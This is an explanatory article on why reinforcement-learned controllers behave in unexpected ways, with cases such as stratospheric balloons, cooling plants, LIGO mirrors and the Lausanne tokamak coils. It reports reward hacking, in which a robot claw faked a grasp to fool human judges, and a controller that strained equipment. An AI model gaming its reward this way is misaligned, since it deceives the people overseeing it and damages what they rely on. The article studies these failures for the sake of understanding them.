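# Unexpected behaviour in AI-trained control systems: how it arises and why it is hard to predict

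## Learned controllers and what counts as unexpected

A control system keeps a machine or process near a desired condition by measuring what it does and correcting it. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the correction rule themselves. Increasingly, they let software find the rule by trial and error, for systems such as fusion devices, cooling plants and high-altitude balloons. Training adjusts the rule until the machine gets a high numerical score for performance. Occasionally, the resulting rule achieves its score in a way that none of the engineers intended. It may work better than anything they had in mind, damage the machine, or raise the score without doing the real task.

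In one simple example, the software company smartR AI wanted a £200 toy robot arm to keep a ping-pong ball bouncing on a paddle. Oliver King-Smith, the company's chief executive, writes in *AI-Powered Control Systems* that the engineers gave the learning software two performance goals instead of programming the arm's movements. After training, the arm balanced the ball on the paddle while moving up and down. When the engineers added a third goal, the arm bounced the ball as they had wanted. King-Smith does not say what the goals were, and he is describing his own company's product, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

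### Feedback and the hand-designed controller

A household thermostat has all the parts of a control system. In the terms of a University of Illinois lecture course, the plant is the system under control, here the house and its heating. A sensor measures the air temperature, an actuator (the switch or valve that fires the boiler) acts on the plant, and the controller turns the sensor's signal into a command for the actuator, following a rule called the control law. The simplest thermostat's law is to turn the heat on below 20 degrees and off above. The same law works when people open doors, the weather changes or guests arrive, because it responds to the temperature and not to the cause. The heating changes the temperature, which in turn determines whether the heating stays on. Engineers call this feedback, and they call the controller and plant together a closed loop. A timer that fires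 the boiler from six to eight each morning, whatever the temperature, does not form a closed loop.

Most industrial controllers use a finer law than on and off. The commonest is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Åström and Hägglund (2019) offer the educated guess that industry installs control loops in the billions each year. A PID controller works on the error *e*, which is the desired value minus the measured one, and computes its command *u* at time *t* as

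u(t) = K₁ e(t) + K₂ ∫ e(τ) dτ + K₃ de(t)/dt

The first term is proportional to the present error, so a room two degrees too cold gets twice as much heating from it as a room one degree too cold. Used alone, this term tends to settle a little short of the target, since it needs some error to produce any output. The integral term adds up past errors and keeps growing until the shortfall is gone. The derivative term extrapolates the current trend, so the heating eases off before the room overshoots. An engineer tunes the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ for each plant. A working controller needs more than the formula, and Lund University's lecture slides *PID Control* list filtering, actuator limits and several other complications. But a person chose each part of the controller for a reason and can usually explain what it does.

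Even so, a loop can behave quite unlike its parts. Treat the controller and the plant as simple multipliers, C and P. If nothing disturbs the loop, the measured output Y follows the desired value R according to

Y = R × PC / (1 + PC)

If PC is 9, the output reaches 90 per cent of the target; if PC is 99, it reaches 99 per cent. In this formula, a stronger correction always brings the output closer to the target, but the Illinois lecture notes warn that this result is too good to be true. Real plants respond late. A strong correction based on an old measurement overshoots, the next one overshoots the other way, and the loop oscillates even though neither the controller nor the plant does so alone. Builders of steam engines had to deal with this problem in the governor, the spinning device that holds an engine's speed steady. England had more than 75,000 governors by the time James Clerk Maxwell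 published the first theoretical study of them in 1868.

### A controller found by trial and error

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written law with a policy, a rule from sensor readings to commands that training adjusts. The policy is nowadays usually a neural network, which holds a large quantity of adjustable numbers where the PID formula has three. Four further terms describe the training. The state is the condition of the plant at a given moment, in enough detail to predict what a command will do next. An action is a command to the actuators. The reward is a number that the training program computes after each action, and the return is the total of the rewards over time. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight:

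G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Here G is the return, the r's are the successive rewards, and γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. The training algorithm tries actions, records the returns that follow, and changes the policy so that actions with higher returns become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for bringing a mug closer to the sink and penalised for breaking it.

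In the ping-pong arm, the policy received the ball's position from an inexpensive camera and the joint angles that the arm reported. A single reading leaves out the ball's speed, which is part of the state, and policies commonly have to work from such incomplete readings. MotrixLab's *Ping Pong Ball Bouncing* describes a similar exercise with an industrial arm, in which each action is a change of position for each of six joints. The task is to keep the ball bouncing as close as possible to a set height and horizontal position.

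Such a description contains no instructions for hitting the ball. *Learning Prioritized Control of Motor Primitives* (2012) takes an older approach that includes them, dividing the same task into hitting the ball upward, moving the racket under it before the hit, and tilting the racket to steer it. A controller built from those movements will hit the ball, even if badly, whereas a policy shaped only by a reward may never hit it.

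The difference grows with the size of the installation. In a 2023 interview on the podcast TalkRL, Martin Riedmiller of Google DeepMind described the control system that physicists in Lausanne had built for a fusion experiment. One component estimated the state of the plasma, the hot gas inside the machine, from the measurements, and a separately calibrated PID controller then drove each magnetic coil. His team's learned policy computed 19 commands directly from the measurements, 10,000 times a second. It has no stages comparable to those an engineer can check one by one in the older design.

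Trial and error takes many trials, and engineers rarely run them all on the real machine. Riedmiller's team could make a handful of attempts on one day and then had to wait a week for the next, so they trained in a simulator, a program that computes the plant's response from known physics. Where no adequate simulator exists, engineers can fit a surrogate model, which learns the plant's responses from data. The makers of the ping-pong arm used a surrogate that also estimated how reliable its own predictions were. Once the policy did well on the surrogate, they ran it on the real arm, collected fresh data, updated the surrogate and repeated the process. King-Smith says this took less than 1 per cent of the data needed to train on the arm alone, but he gives no measurements to support the figure.

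Training can also start from recorded data. Google Research's *Table Tennis* describes a robot whose training began with a small record of unaimed hits. The policy first learned to reproduce the hits that had reached a given spot, then improved by practising on randomly set targets. This method uses imitation instead of a designer's reward, but it raises the same question of what the finished policy will do. Finally, some groups train on the live plant. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks* (2025) reports training directly on soft robots, which are hard to model because their responses vary with strain, fatigue and manufacture. The training setting affects which surprises are possible. A policy can exploit an error in a simulator or surrogate that the real machine does not share, while training on the live plant exposes the machine to every failed attempt.

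### Emergent behaviour

In a control system, emergent behaviour is behaviour of the closed loop that no designer specified and that is not apparent from the individual parts. The balanced ball is an example, since nobody could have found it by examining the camera, the paddle or the motors alone. The swinging of an over-corrected steam engine is also emergent, although it involves no learning. Strictly, the strokes that the arm made after the third goal are emergent too, because the engineers specified only goals. Reinforcement learning therefore normally produces emergent behaviour, and only some of it is unexpected.

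Emergent behaviour recurs on working hardware whenever the same conditions return. A random fault, such as a failed camera or a slipping motor, makes one robot arm misbehave, perhaps on one afternoon, and replacing the part fixes it.

It also differs from a software bug, in which a program departs from what its author meant it to compute, as when someone types a plus for a minus. The program that trained the ping-pong arm may have contained no such error, since it raised the score as its authors wrote it to do. The distinction is less clear when a simulator has a bug and training produces a policy that exploits it. In that case the bug is in the simulator, and the exploitation of it is emergent. Fixing the bug changes what the next round of training will produce but does not change the policy already trained.

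In the literature on large language models, as Dharna and colleagues explain, emergent abilities are capabilities that developers did not explicitly train for and that smaller models lack. In control, emergence is judged by comparing a loop with its components, so even a governor made of two iron balls on a spindle can show emergent behaviour.

### Whose expectation

Whether a behaviour is unexpected depends on the observer as well as the machine. Libratus, a program that beat leading poker professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars when the pot held only one or two hundred. This surprised the experts because strong players had long ignored such bets, which they associated with bad players. Noam Brown, who led the project, recalled that the professionals struggled badly against these bets and that large bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

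In other cases the experts already knew the solution. Dharna and colleagues trained programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Programs that learned independently betrayed each other continually. Programs trained to take into account how their opponent would learn arrived at tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Game theorists had studied that strategy for decades, but it surprised the researchers because nobody had supplied it to the programs.

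A claim that a controller did something unexpected is incomplete unless it specifies who expected something else. Expectations can also differ between professions. In the fusion experiment, the learned controller steadied the plasma with coils meant for another purpose. The physicists were astonished that this worked, but they knew that it strained the machine, and Riedmiller's team did not. With the ping-pong arm, the engineers who set the goals were the ones who expected something else. Someone told only to keep a ball moving on a paddle might well have thought of balancing it first.

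### Improvements, broken requirements and empty scores

An engineer cannot decide whether to keep a solution based only on how surprising it is. The engineer also needs to distinguish the proxy reward, the score used in training, from the true objective, which is what the designers want, including requirements they never wrote down. Unexpected solutions worth discussing do well on the proxy reward but vary in how well they meet the true objective.

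A learning thermostat might be rewarded for bringing the sensor reading closer to 20 degrees and penalized for the fuel the boiler burns. Training might produce a policy that shuts off the boiler well before the room is warm, because the heat already in the radiators will finish warming it. This policy gives the owner the same comfort for less fuel, so it is an improvement whether or not any engineer had thought of it. Libratus's large bets were an improvement in the same sense.

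Training might instead produce a policy that holds the temperature precisely by firing the boiler in bursts of a few seconds. The house is warm, but the boiler wears out in a year, which breaks an unwritten requirement. The fusion coils are a real example of this. Riedmiller also considered that discovery a physical insight, so a solution can be valuable even when it is unacceptable.

Or suppose that one small radiator stands beside the sensor. A policy that heats only that radiator keeps the reading at 20 degrees, which satisfies the score, while the bedrooms freeze. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from robotics, in which people watched a screen to judge whether a robot claw had grasped an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to hold the object without ever touching it. Solutions that only satisfy the score are the clearest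 cases of reward hacking, the usual term for gaining reward in an effective but unintended way.

Which description applies depends on what the engineers wanted, not on the movement itself. King-Smith does not name the balancing arm's goals, but suppose the first two were to keep the ball above the paddle and to keep it moving up and down. Balancing achieves both. If the engineers only wanted a ball that rises and falls without dropping, balancing is a simpler method than theirs, and they should have kept it. If they also wanted the cheap motors to last, and the constant lifting wears them out, balancing violates a requirement they didn't write down. If they wanted the ball to bounce, the arm scored well without doing what they wanted.

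MathWorks' *Reinforcement Learning Tutorial* sets the goal of balancing a ping-pong ball on a flat surface attached to a robot arm, so much the same behaviour would be a success there. Film of the arm and a complete log of its rewards would not distinguish these cases. An investigator would have to ask the engineers what they wanted, and the engineers might not have known precisely until they saw the ball sitting on the paddle. Their third goal is better evidence of what they really wanted than their first two.

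### From Wiener to the collected anecdotes

The concern is older than modern reinforcement learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned that machines that learn may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee. He added that they may act too fast for people to intervene, so whoever starts such a machine needs to be sure its purpose is the one they really want. For years afterwards, examples circulated mainly as stories among researchers, many of them in evolutionary computation, where a program breeds generations of candidate designs and keeps those that score best. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected these stories in 2020. In one, a six-legged robot turned upside down and moved quickly without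 its feet touching the ground. A 2026 sequel by Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman, presents 26 accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented and told by the scientists themselves. These collections show that unexpected solutions occur in many kinds of learning system, but they don't measure how often.

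## How trial and error reaches solutions engineers had not considered

Policy-gradient methods, one of the main families of reinforcement learning, improve a controller's policy by repeating one small update, often millions of times. Because the update uses very little information about what the controller did, these methods can arrive at solutions that no engineer would have tried.

### A single update

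During training, the policy does not settle on one command for each state. It gives every possible action a probability, and the training program draws one at random, so the same state leads to different actions on different attempts. The program then records the return, G, from the rewards that follow. Finally, it adjusts the policy's internal numbers, written together as θ:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

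Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action *a* in state *s*. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move θ to make this action more likely in this state. The return and the learning rate α, a constant that the engineers choose, determine how far to move, so doubling the return doubles the size of the move. In a task with many steps, the program makes this adjustment for each action, using the return that followed it. A useless action that happened to come before a good result also becomes more likely, and only the average over many attempts separates it from the actions that helped.

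This formula represents everything the plant did as a single number, the return G. No term represents how the policy obtained that return or whether an engineer would have approved of the action. The update takes account of usual engineering practice only if engineers build it into the reward, the range of allowed commands or the policy with which training begins.

Suppose a policy chooses between a usual action, which always earns a reward of 1.0, and an odd one, which always earns 1.2. The policy stores a preference number for each action and turns these into probabilities with the softmax rule, which raises *e* to the power of each preference and divides each result by their total. The odd action starts with a probability of 1 per cent, and α is 0.1.

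If the program draws the odd action, one update raises that action's probability from 1 per cent to about 1.26 per cent. If it draws the customary action, the odd action's probability falls to about 0.998 per cent, because the customary action also earns a reward. In a typical hundred draws, the odd action's probability falls slightly 99 times and rises by a larger amount once. The falls cancel only five-sixths of the rise, because the customary action's reward of 1.0 is five-sixths of the odd action's 1.2, so the odd action slowly becomes more likely.

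### Why a strategy can stay rare and then take over

The luck of the draw disappears if training follows the exact average of these updates, in a smooth motion with α set to 1. Mathematicians call this exact gradient ascent. The probability *p* of the odd action then grows at the rate

dp/dt = 0.4 p² (1 − p)²

where 0.4 is twice the difference between the rewards. The factor p(1 − p) enters twice, for separate reasons. A policy that seldom tries the odd action seldom receives evidence in its favour. And under the softmax rule, a given change in the preferences moves a very small probability much less than a middling one. Growth at 50 per cent is therefore nearly 640 times as fast as growth at 1 per cent.

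| Training time (units) | Probability of the odd action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.002 |
| 129 | 2% | 1.004 |
| 237 | 10% | 1.020 |
| 270 | 50% | 1.100 |
| 304 | 90% | 1.180 |

The odd action takes about 237 units of time to rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, and the rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes more than half of that. It then takes only about 66 more units to reach 90 per cent. A lower starting point lengthens the wait almost in proportion. From 0.1 per cent, the odd action takes about 2,500 units to reach 10 per cent.

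An engineer watching the average reward would see it rise by less than 2 per cent in the first 237 units, and might reasonably decide that training had finished. Tests of the policy could also mislead, because engineers commonly remove the random variation before deployment and keep only the most likely action. In this example, the controller would always take the customary action if deployed after 250 units, but always the odd one if deployed after 290.

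Real training is less regular. If an odd action has a probability of 1 per cent, a batch of a hundred draws has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it, and a policy cannot learn from an action it never takes. An early lucky draw, however, can bring the change forward. A new strategy may also need several unusual actions in a row. If it needs three, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the full sequence occurs about once in a million attempts.

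In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol on the fifth line. Players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line, but the stone helped AlphaGo win. David Silver of DeepMind, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, attributes such ideas to millions of small discoveries, each of which training kept because it worked at the time.

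### What widens the search

Training can find an unusual solution only if that solution is available to the controller, and one way to make more solutions available is to let the controller set many devices together. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that chose 12 settings together, every five minutes, for the cooling plant of a large site. Even with four values for each continuous setting, there were about 10 million combinations. Fixed rules excluded most of them, and the controller compared the remaining 100,000 or so each time. Such a controller can trade one device off against another, as the fusion controller did with its magnetic coils.

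Each additional decision multiplies the possibilities further. A balloon that can rise, fall or stay where it is has 59,049 possible plans over ten decisions and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ over a hundred. If the return covers the whole period, training can also favour an action that makes things worse at first but brings a larger benefit much later. Engineers sometimes give up this advantage to make learning easier. Luo's team had the controller look only 15 minutes ahead. They used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers, because a change in that number commits the plant for two hours.

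Random variation in the policy's actions, which engineers call exploration noise, provides evidence of what those actions do. Luo's team had about ten times as much data from the site's old rule-based controller as from their own, but the old controller had repeated much the same commands. Neural networks trained on its records learned to predict energy use from the surrounding conditions and made no use of the commands. The team therefore trained only on records from the learned controller, which made an exploratory choice 5 per cent of the time, favouring commands whose predicted results were promising but uncertain.

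Those records accumulated slowly, at about 300 a day, because the team had no adequate simulator. Loon, a sister company of Google that flew balloons carrying internet equipment, had one. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports that Loon's engineers trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. The company's whole fleet had taken years to fly its first million real hours. A one-in-a-million sequence can occur many times in that much simulated flight.

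The controllers in the following cases all favoured actions according to a score, as the formula above does, but none used its plain update. Loon's controller estimated the return of each action and took the one with the highest estimate. The cooling controllers predicted the energy use of many possible commands and searched among them. At LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, one network proposed actions while a second estimated their returns. The accounts of these cases come mainly from the systems' builders, who have more reason to publish successes than failures.

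### Balloons in the stratosphere

A Loon balloon had no engine. A solar-powered pump added or removed air to make it heavier or lighter, so it could sink or rise into a wind blowing the right way. The project's best-known surprise was a zig-zag manoeuvre, similar to what sailors call tacking. Candido (2019) recalls in *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight* that human operators had tended to choose the straightest paths possible, but the automatic system sometimes sent a balloon far off course, almost backwards, before resuming. The engineers were so surprised that they overrode the system the first time. When they later let a balloon complete the manoeuvre, it set a record time from Puerto Rico to Peru.

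That zig-zag was emergent, but it came from a planner that engineers had built by hand, not from reinforcement learning. Candido described it in July 2019, the month Loon first flew a controller trained by reinforcement learning, as something the engineers had already seen over a million hours of flight. He attributes other surprises to the same planner, including balloons that waited over an empty patch of ocean in late 2017 for the wind to change. The planner combined statistical learning techniques with conventional control theory and rules written by experts, and it planned routes through forecast winds.

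The learned controller had a different task, keeping a balloon near a fixed point. Candido and his colleagues had spent years adjusting Loon's existing program for this, StationSeeker. In the first test, above Peru, the team flew one balloon under each controller, and the learned one stayed closer to the target throughout. It also tacked neatly through a small local wind pattern and flew more smoothly than StationSeeker, although the engineers had thought a machine-trained controller might fly more roughly.

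Results from one pair of balloons are weak evidence, so the team ran a longer, 39-day test at a Pacific location where StationSeeker was known to do very well. The learned controller guided a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours, aiming to keep them within 50 kilometres of a chosen point. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL* (tkukurin, 2020), a set of reading notes on the team's scientific paper, reports that the learned controller was in range 79 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for StationSeeker. It used 29 watts while in range, against StationSeeker's 33. Outside the range it used more power, 55 watts against 39, but returned in 3.3 hours instead of 5.

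After watching both controllers, Candido could explain the difference. StationSeeker steered balloons quickly towards the centre, often overshot and had to turn back, which produced a figure of eight. The stated objective was only to stay within the circle, and the learned controller let balloons drift anywhere inside it as passively as possible. This left more energy for the return when a balloon did leave the circle.

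### Cooling plants

Large cooling plants commonly use two machines in sequence. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, moves heat from the water that cools the building to a second circuit, the condenser water. An outdoor cooling tower then releases the heat by evaporation. Running the tower harder uses more power, but it makes the condenser water colder, so the chiller needs less. The cheapest balance between the two depends on the weather, the demand and which machines are running.

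Google first used a learned system to advise the operators of its data centres, which cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 per cent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system then began issuing commands itself. Google limited it to a narrower range of operation for safety and accepted smaller savings. Compared with the plants' earlier record, the electrical power needed for each unit of cooling was 12 per cent lower at launch and around 30 per cent lower nine months later.

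The operators had learned from the advisory system to spread the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer. The autonomous system surprised them again by using winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Both methods make physical sense, and the operators could follow the reasoning after seeing the result. The size of the gain is less certain, because Gamble and Gao compared a twelve-month average with the period before automatic control. That average evens out seasonal differences but not the effects of other changes in the equipment or its use.

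Luo and colleagues measured their controller more carefully, at a university and at a building complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and a rule-based one from the manufacturer Trane ran on alternate days. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the complex. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers beforehand, which makes the comparison stricter. But the team also corrected software during the trials, so the results come from a system that was still being developed rather than from one fixed policy.

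Most of the saving came in cool weather and at low demand, when the machines had spare capacity and the AI controller had more choices. The team found that it often set the condenser water temperature lower than the rule-based controller did. The rule-based controller kept that setting constant, at least in the hours the team examined.

The controller also compensated for a faulty sensor. At one site, the supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C), measured by a sensor in the main pipe. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main one, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water at 43 °F and wasted energy. The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the water in the main pipe to exactly 45 °F. Someone who saw only the 47 °F command might have thought it broke the limit. The correction was right only while the difference between the two sensors stayed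 at 2 °F.

### Mirrors in a gravitational-wave observatory

LIGO detects ripples in space by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors about four kilometres apart. Even a strong signal moves the mirrors by only about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, while the ground moves about ten trillion times as far, so controllers have to keep the mirrors aligned. The alignment sensors give a useful signal below about 3 hertz (cycles per second), but they produce mostly noise between 10 and 30 hertz. A controller that responds to this noise shakes the mirrors at frequencies where astronomers want to observe.

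Control loops keep the mirrors of a gravitational wave observatory aligned, but their corrections inject noise. A weaker response would inject less noise but might let the mirrors drift out of alignment. Engineers had refined the existing controller for more than a decade, but it still did not fully meet its specification. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to control the most difficult of these loops, using a simulator fitted to measurements of the real instrument.

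The reward combined three scores, each between 0 and 1, for keeping the mirrors aligned, staying quiet between 8 and 30 hertz, and avoiding excessive activity at higher frequencies. The program multiplied the scores instead of adding them, so a policy could not make up for failing on one by doing well on the others. A policy that earned 0.95 on two scores and 0.05 on the third received a reward of only about 0.045. The high-frequency score was added because training without it sometimes produced policies that were quiet in the 8 to 30 hertz band but noisy above it.

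On 5 December 2024 the network ran the loop at LIGO's Livingston observatory for more than ten minutes, and the team compared its noise with that of the standard controller before and after. Between 10 and 30 hertz the network injected over 30 times less noise than the standard controller, and in some narrower bands up to 100 times less. The team had asked for at least a tenfold reduction, so only the size of the gain was surprising.

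The result is also harder to explain than the balloons' waiting or the colder condenser water. Measurements show that the network acts about as strongly as its predecessor below 3 hertz and much more weakly above that. But it computes each command by passing the last 256 readings, one second of data, through many layers of adjustable numbers, so an engineer can describe what it achieves without being able to write down its rule.

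### Known methods, better tuned?

Even if all these measurements are correct, the controllers may only have found better settings for the usual controls, as a patient engineer might have done, rather than anything new. Some of these systems may not even count as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trials at the two commercial sites as reinforcement learning, but not Google's data centres, unless a public primary source shows that the controller was more than predictive control. In predictive control, an established method, a program forecasts the results of possible commands and picks the best. Gamble and Gao's description fits that method. But Luo and colleagues, who include engineers from DeepMind and Google, call the data-centre algorithm similar to their own, which they retrained every day on the results of its own commands.

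LIGO offers the most direct test, because Buchli's team also designed controllers with convex optimisation, an established technique for finding the best simple controller that meets stated requirements. In simulation, these controllers had noise levels similar to the network's. The team judged them unfit for the observatory because they reacted very aggressively to disturbances and would have been unstable on their own if the control loop had broken. Known methods could therefore match the network's low noise in simulation, but the network also behaved safely enough to try on the instrument. The comparison with the standard controller also somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because LIGO's engineers deliberately give up performance for reliability over long observing runs, whereas the learned controllers had run for well over an hour in total.

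The objection is stronger for the commercial cooling plants. Any specialist knows that colder condenser water helps a chiller, and could have written a finer rule for it. Luo's team also tested each new version of their prediction model against a few dozen relationships that experts expected to hold, and came to rely mainly on the results when deciding whether to deploy it. A solution that contradicted the experts' understanding of the plant would have had little chance of passing.

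The balloons fall between these cases. StationSeeker already chose winds that carried a balloon roughly towards its target and looked for slow winds once the balloon arrived, so the learned controller used no new manoeuvres. It differed in when it used energy, and the engineers had not found that pattern in years of adjusting StationSeeker.

The solutions were hard to foresee, even for the people who knew the system best, although the sceptic is right that none of these controllers relied on unfamiliar physics. Candido had built the planner that produced the zig-zag, and he still had to stare at the route for some time before he understood it.

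## What the objective leaves out

The operators of the balloons, cooling plants and mirrors had reason to welcome their controllers' unexpected behaviour. At the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, a learned controller also did what its designers had rewarded, but the physicists who ran the machine asked the designers to prevent this behaviour in future, because the reward had left out a drawback that the physicists took for granted.

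### The Lausanne coils

The machine is the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV). A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a hot plasma away from the walls. TCV's vessel is 1.5 metres high, and the machine has 19 coils that a controller can adjust. Without constant correction, the plasma drifts into the wall, where it loses its heat and may damage the vessel.

In the older design, which uses separate PID controllers, engineers first work out the coil currents for a planned plasma shape (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022, *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, *Nature*). They also have to keep the controllers for the plasma's height, its distance from the centre of the ring and its electric current from disturbing one another. In this design, ohmic coils drive the current through the plasma, as one winding of a transformer drives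 a current in another, while poloidal field coils position and shape the plasma.

The team from DeepMind and the Swiss centre replaced this arrangement with one neural network that controlled all the coils and received about 90 measurements. They trained it in a simulator, usually for one to three days with 5,000 simulations running in parallel, and then ran it on the TCV without further adjustment. The program scored each error, such as the distance between the plasma's edge and the desired outline, from 0 to 1 and combined the scores into a single reward. If a policy broke a stated limit, such as one on the current in a coil, or entered conditions that the simulator modelled badly, the simulation ended and the policy incurred a large penalty. The team kept other requirements to a minimum. Degrave and colleagues recommend a "minimally specified" reward because it gives the learning algorithm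 the most freedom in how to reach the goal.

In a test lasting about a second, the network's typical error was 0.5 per cent in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's outline, within the 2 centimetres the team considered a reasonable aim. When the reward specified only the plasma's position and current, leaving its shape open, the policy produced a rounder plasma, which removes a vertical instability that engineers otherwise have to correct. Policies could also sustain the plasma current with changing combinations of ohmic and poloidal coils, which existing controllers typically keep strictly separate. Degrave and colleagues present both behaviours as hints of what learned control might achieve.

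Martin Riedmiller, one of the paper's authors, said in his TalkRL interview that the network had used coils meant for a different purpose. An engineer designing a PID controller would never have used them that way, because of the mechanical strain. The physicists feared that the strain would eventually break something and asked the team not to do it again. The team added a constraint, which Riedmiller described as "Do not use the coils in that way", and training produced a different policy.

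The strain and the request come from Riedmiller's account, and the *Nature* paper's discussion of unusual behaviours mentions neither. The mixing of ohmic and poloidal coils may be the same episode, but Riedmiller did not name the coils, so the link is a guess. Accounts of the retraining also differ. Riedmiller described only a limit on how the network could use the coils, but Dharna and colleagues, who retell the interview, write that the team took them away from the network altogether. Riedmiller's story is one person's recollection, but he was directly involved and it does not flatter the designers.

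Felici (2022), a physicist on the Swiss side, lists 18 possible components of the reward in his slides *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Most describe the plasma, but a few concern the equipment, including the currents in some of the coils and a penalty for exceeding the voltage limits. None measures mechanical force. The simulation software could monitor limits on coil currents and forces, so a measure of force may have been available, though Felici does not say whether training used this feature.

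The physicists may have seen no reason to warn DeepMind's engineers about the strain, since none of their own controllers would have used the coils that way. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces many flawed rewards to this kind of gap, in which people choose a reward based on a mistaken belief about what the learning system will do with it. In later work, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) report more accurate control of the TCV and shorter training in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, and *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to an American tokamak.

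### A missing cost in numbers

A small calculation shows how leaving out one cost can turn an improvement into damage. Suppose that two actuators, *a* and *b*, must supply 10 units of force between them, and that training minimises the running cost

a² + 0.25 b²

so a lower score is better. By custom, engineers use only *a*, which costs 100. An optimiser shifts most of the load to *b*, because *b* is cheaper to run. It settles at a = 2 and b = 8, where a little more force from either actuator would cost the same, and the score falls to 20.

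Suppose that *b* was not designed for this work and that using it causes wear at a cost of 2b², which the score omits. The true cost is then a² + 2.25b².

| Force from *b* | Score used in training | True cost, with wear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (custom) | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 65 | 73 |
| 3.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 4 | 40 | 72 |
| 6 | 25 | 97 |
| 8 (optimiser's choice) | 20 | 148 |

For the first three units or so, the score and the true cost fall together. An engineer who checked the wear at that stage would find the new method a real improvement. After that, the score keeps falling while the true cost rises, and the last two units improve the score by only 5 but add 51 to the true cost. The true cost of the optimiser's solution ends up about 50% higher than that of the customary method it replaced.

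The engineers' custom was not the best choice either, because the lowest true cost is about 69, at roughly a = 6.9 and b = 3.1. If they respond to the wear by forbidding any use of *b*, the cost returns to 100. It therefore matters whether the Lausanne team removed the coils or only restricted them.

An omission does not always make the result worse than custom. If the wear cost were b² instead of 2b², the optimiser's solution would have a true cost of 84, still better than 100. The two methods would cost the same if the wear cost were 1.25b². The training program reports a score of 20 in all these cases, so an engineer cannot tell from the score which one applies.

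### When the loss has no floor

The damage in this example stops at 148, because taking more than 8 units from *b* would raise the running cost again. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out conditions under which the damage has no such limit.

In one model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot keeps improving its reward indefinitely.

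If this process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into something in the reward and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Reaching those minimums may be harmless if they are not very low. The main theorem gives the conditions for real harm. Write U(s) for the person's utility in state *s*, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the state is physically possible. For every level of utility *u*, the set of states with

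C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

must be compact. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. If this holds, and if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually drives utility below any level one cares to name. This happens whichever attributes the reward includes and however the robot does its optimising. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold, since each further gain in a rewarded attribute is worth less compared with what the person gives up for it.

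Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100, so the best result is 5 of each, with a utility of 20. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no value can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a utility of about 14. In the published simulation, utility rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting value, whichever two attributes the reward included.

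Many control systems will not meet these assumptions. The two actuators do not, because wear on *b* beyond 8 units frees nothing that would improve the score. Training also ends at some point, and engineers can change the reward. But even a limited loss, such as one broken coil, may be enough to cause trouble in a physical plant.

The same model yields two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every missing attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its reward is a gain for the person. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of what is missing. The second is for the person to keep rewriting the reward to include whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement up to a point, as long as the robot changes the world slowly between revisions and lowers a missing attribute only where doing so raises a rewarded one. The Lausanne physicists did something similar when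 they saw a result and asked for a new constraint. They could do this because experiments on the TCV last only a second or two and the machine survived the experiment in question.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

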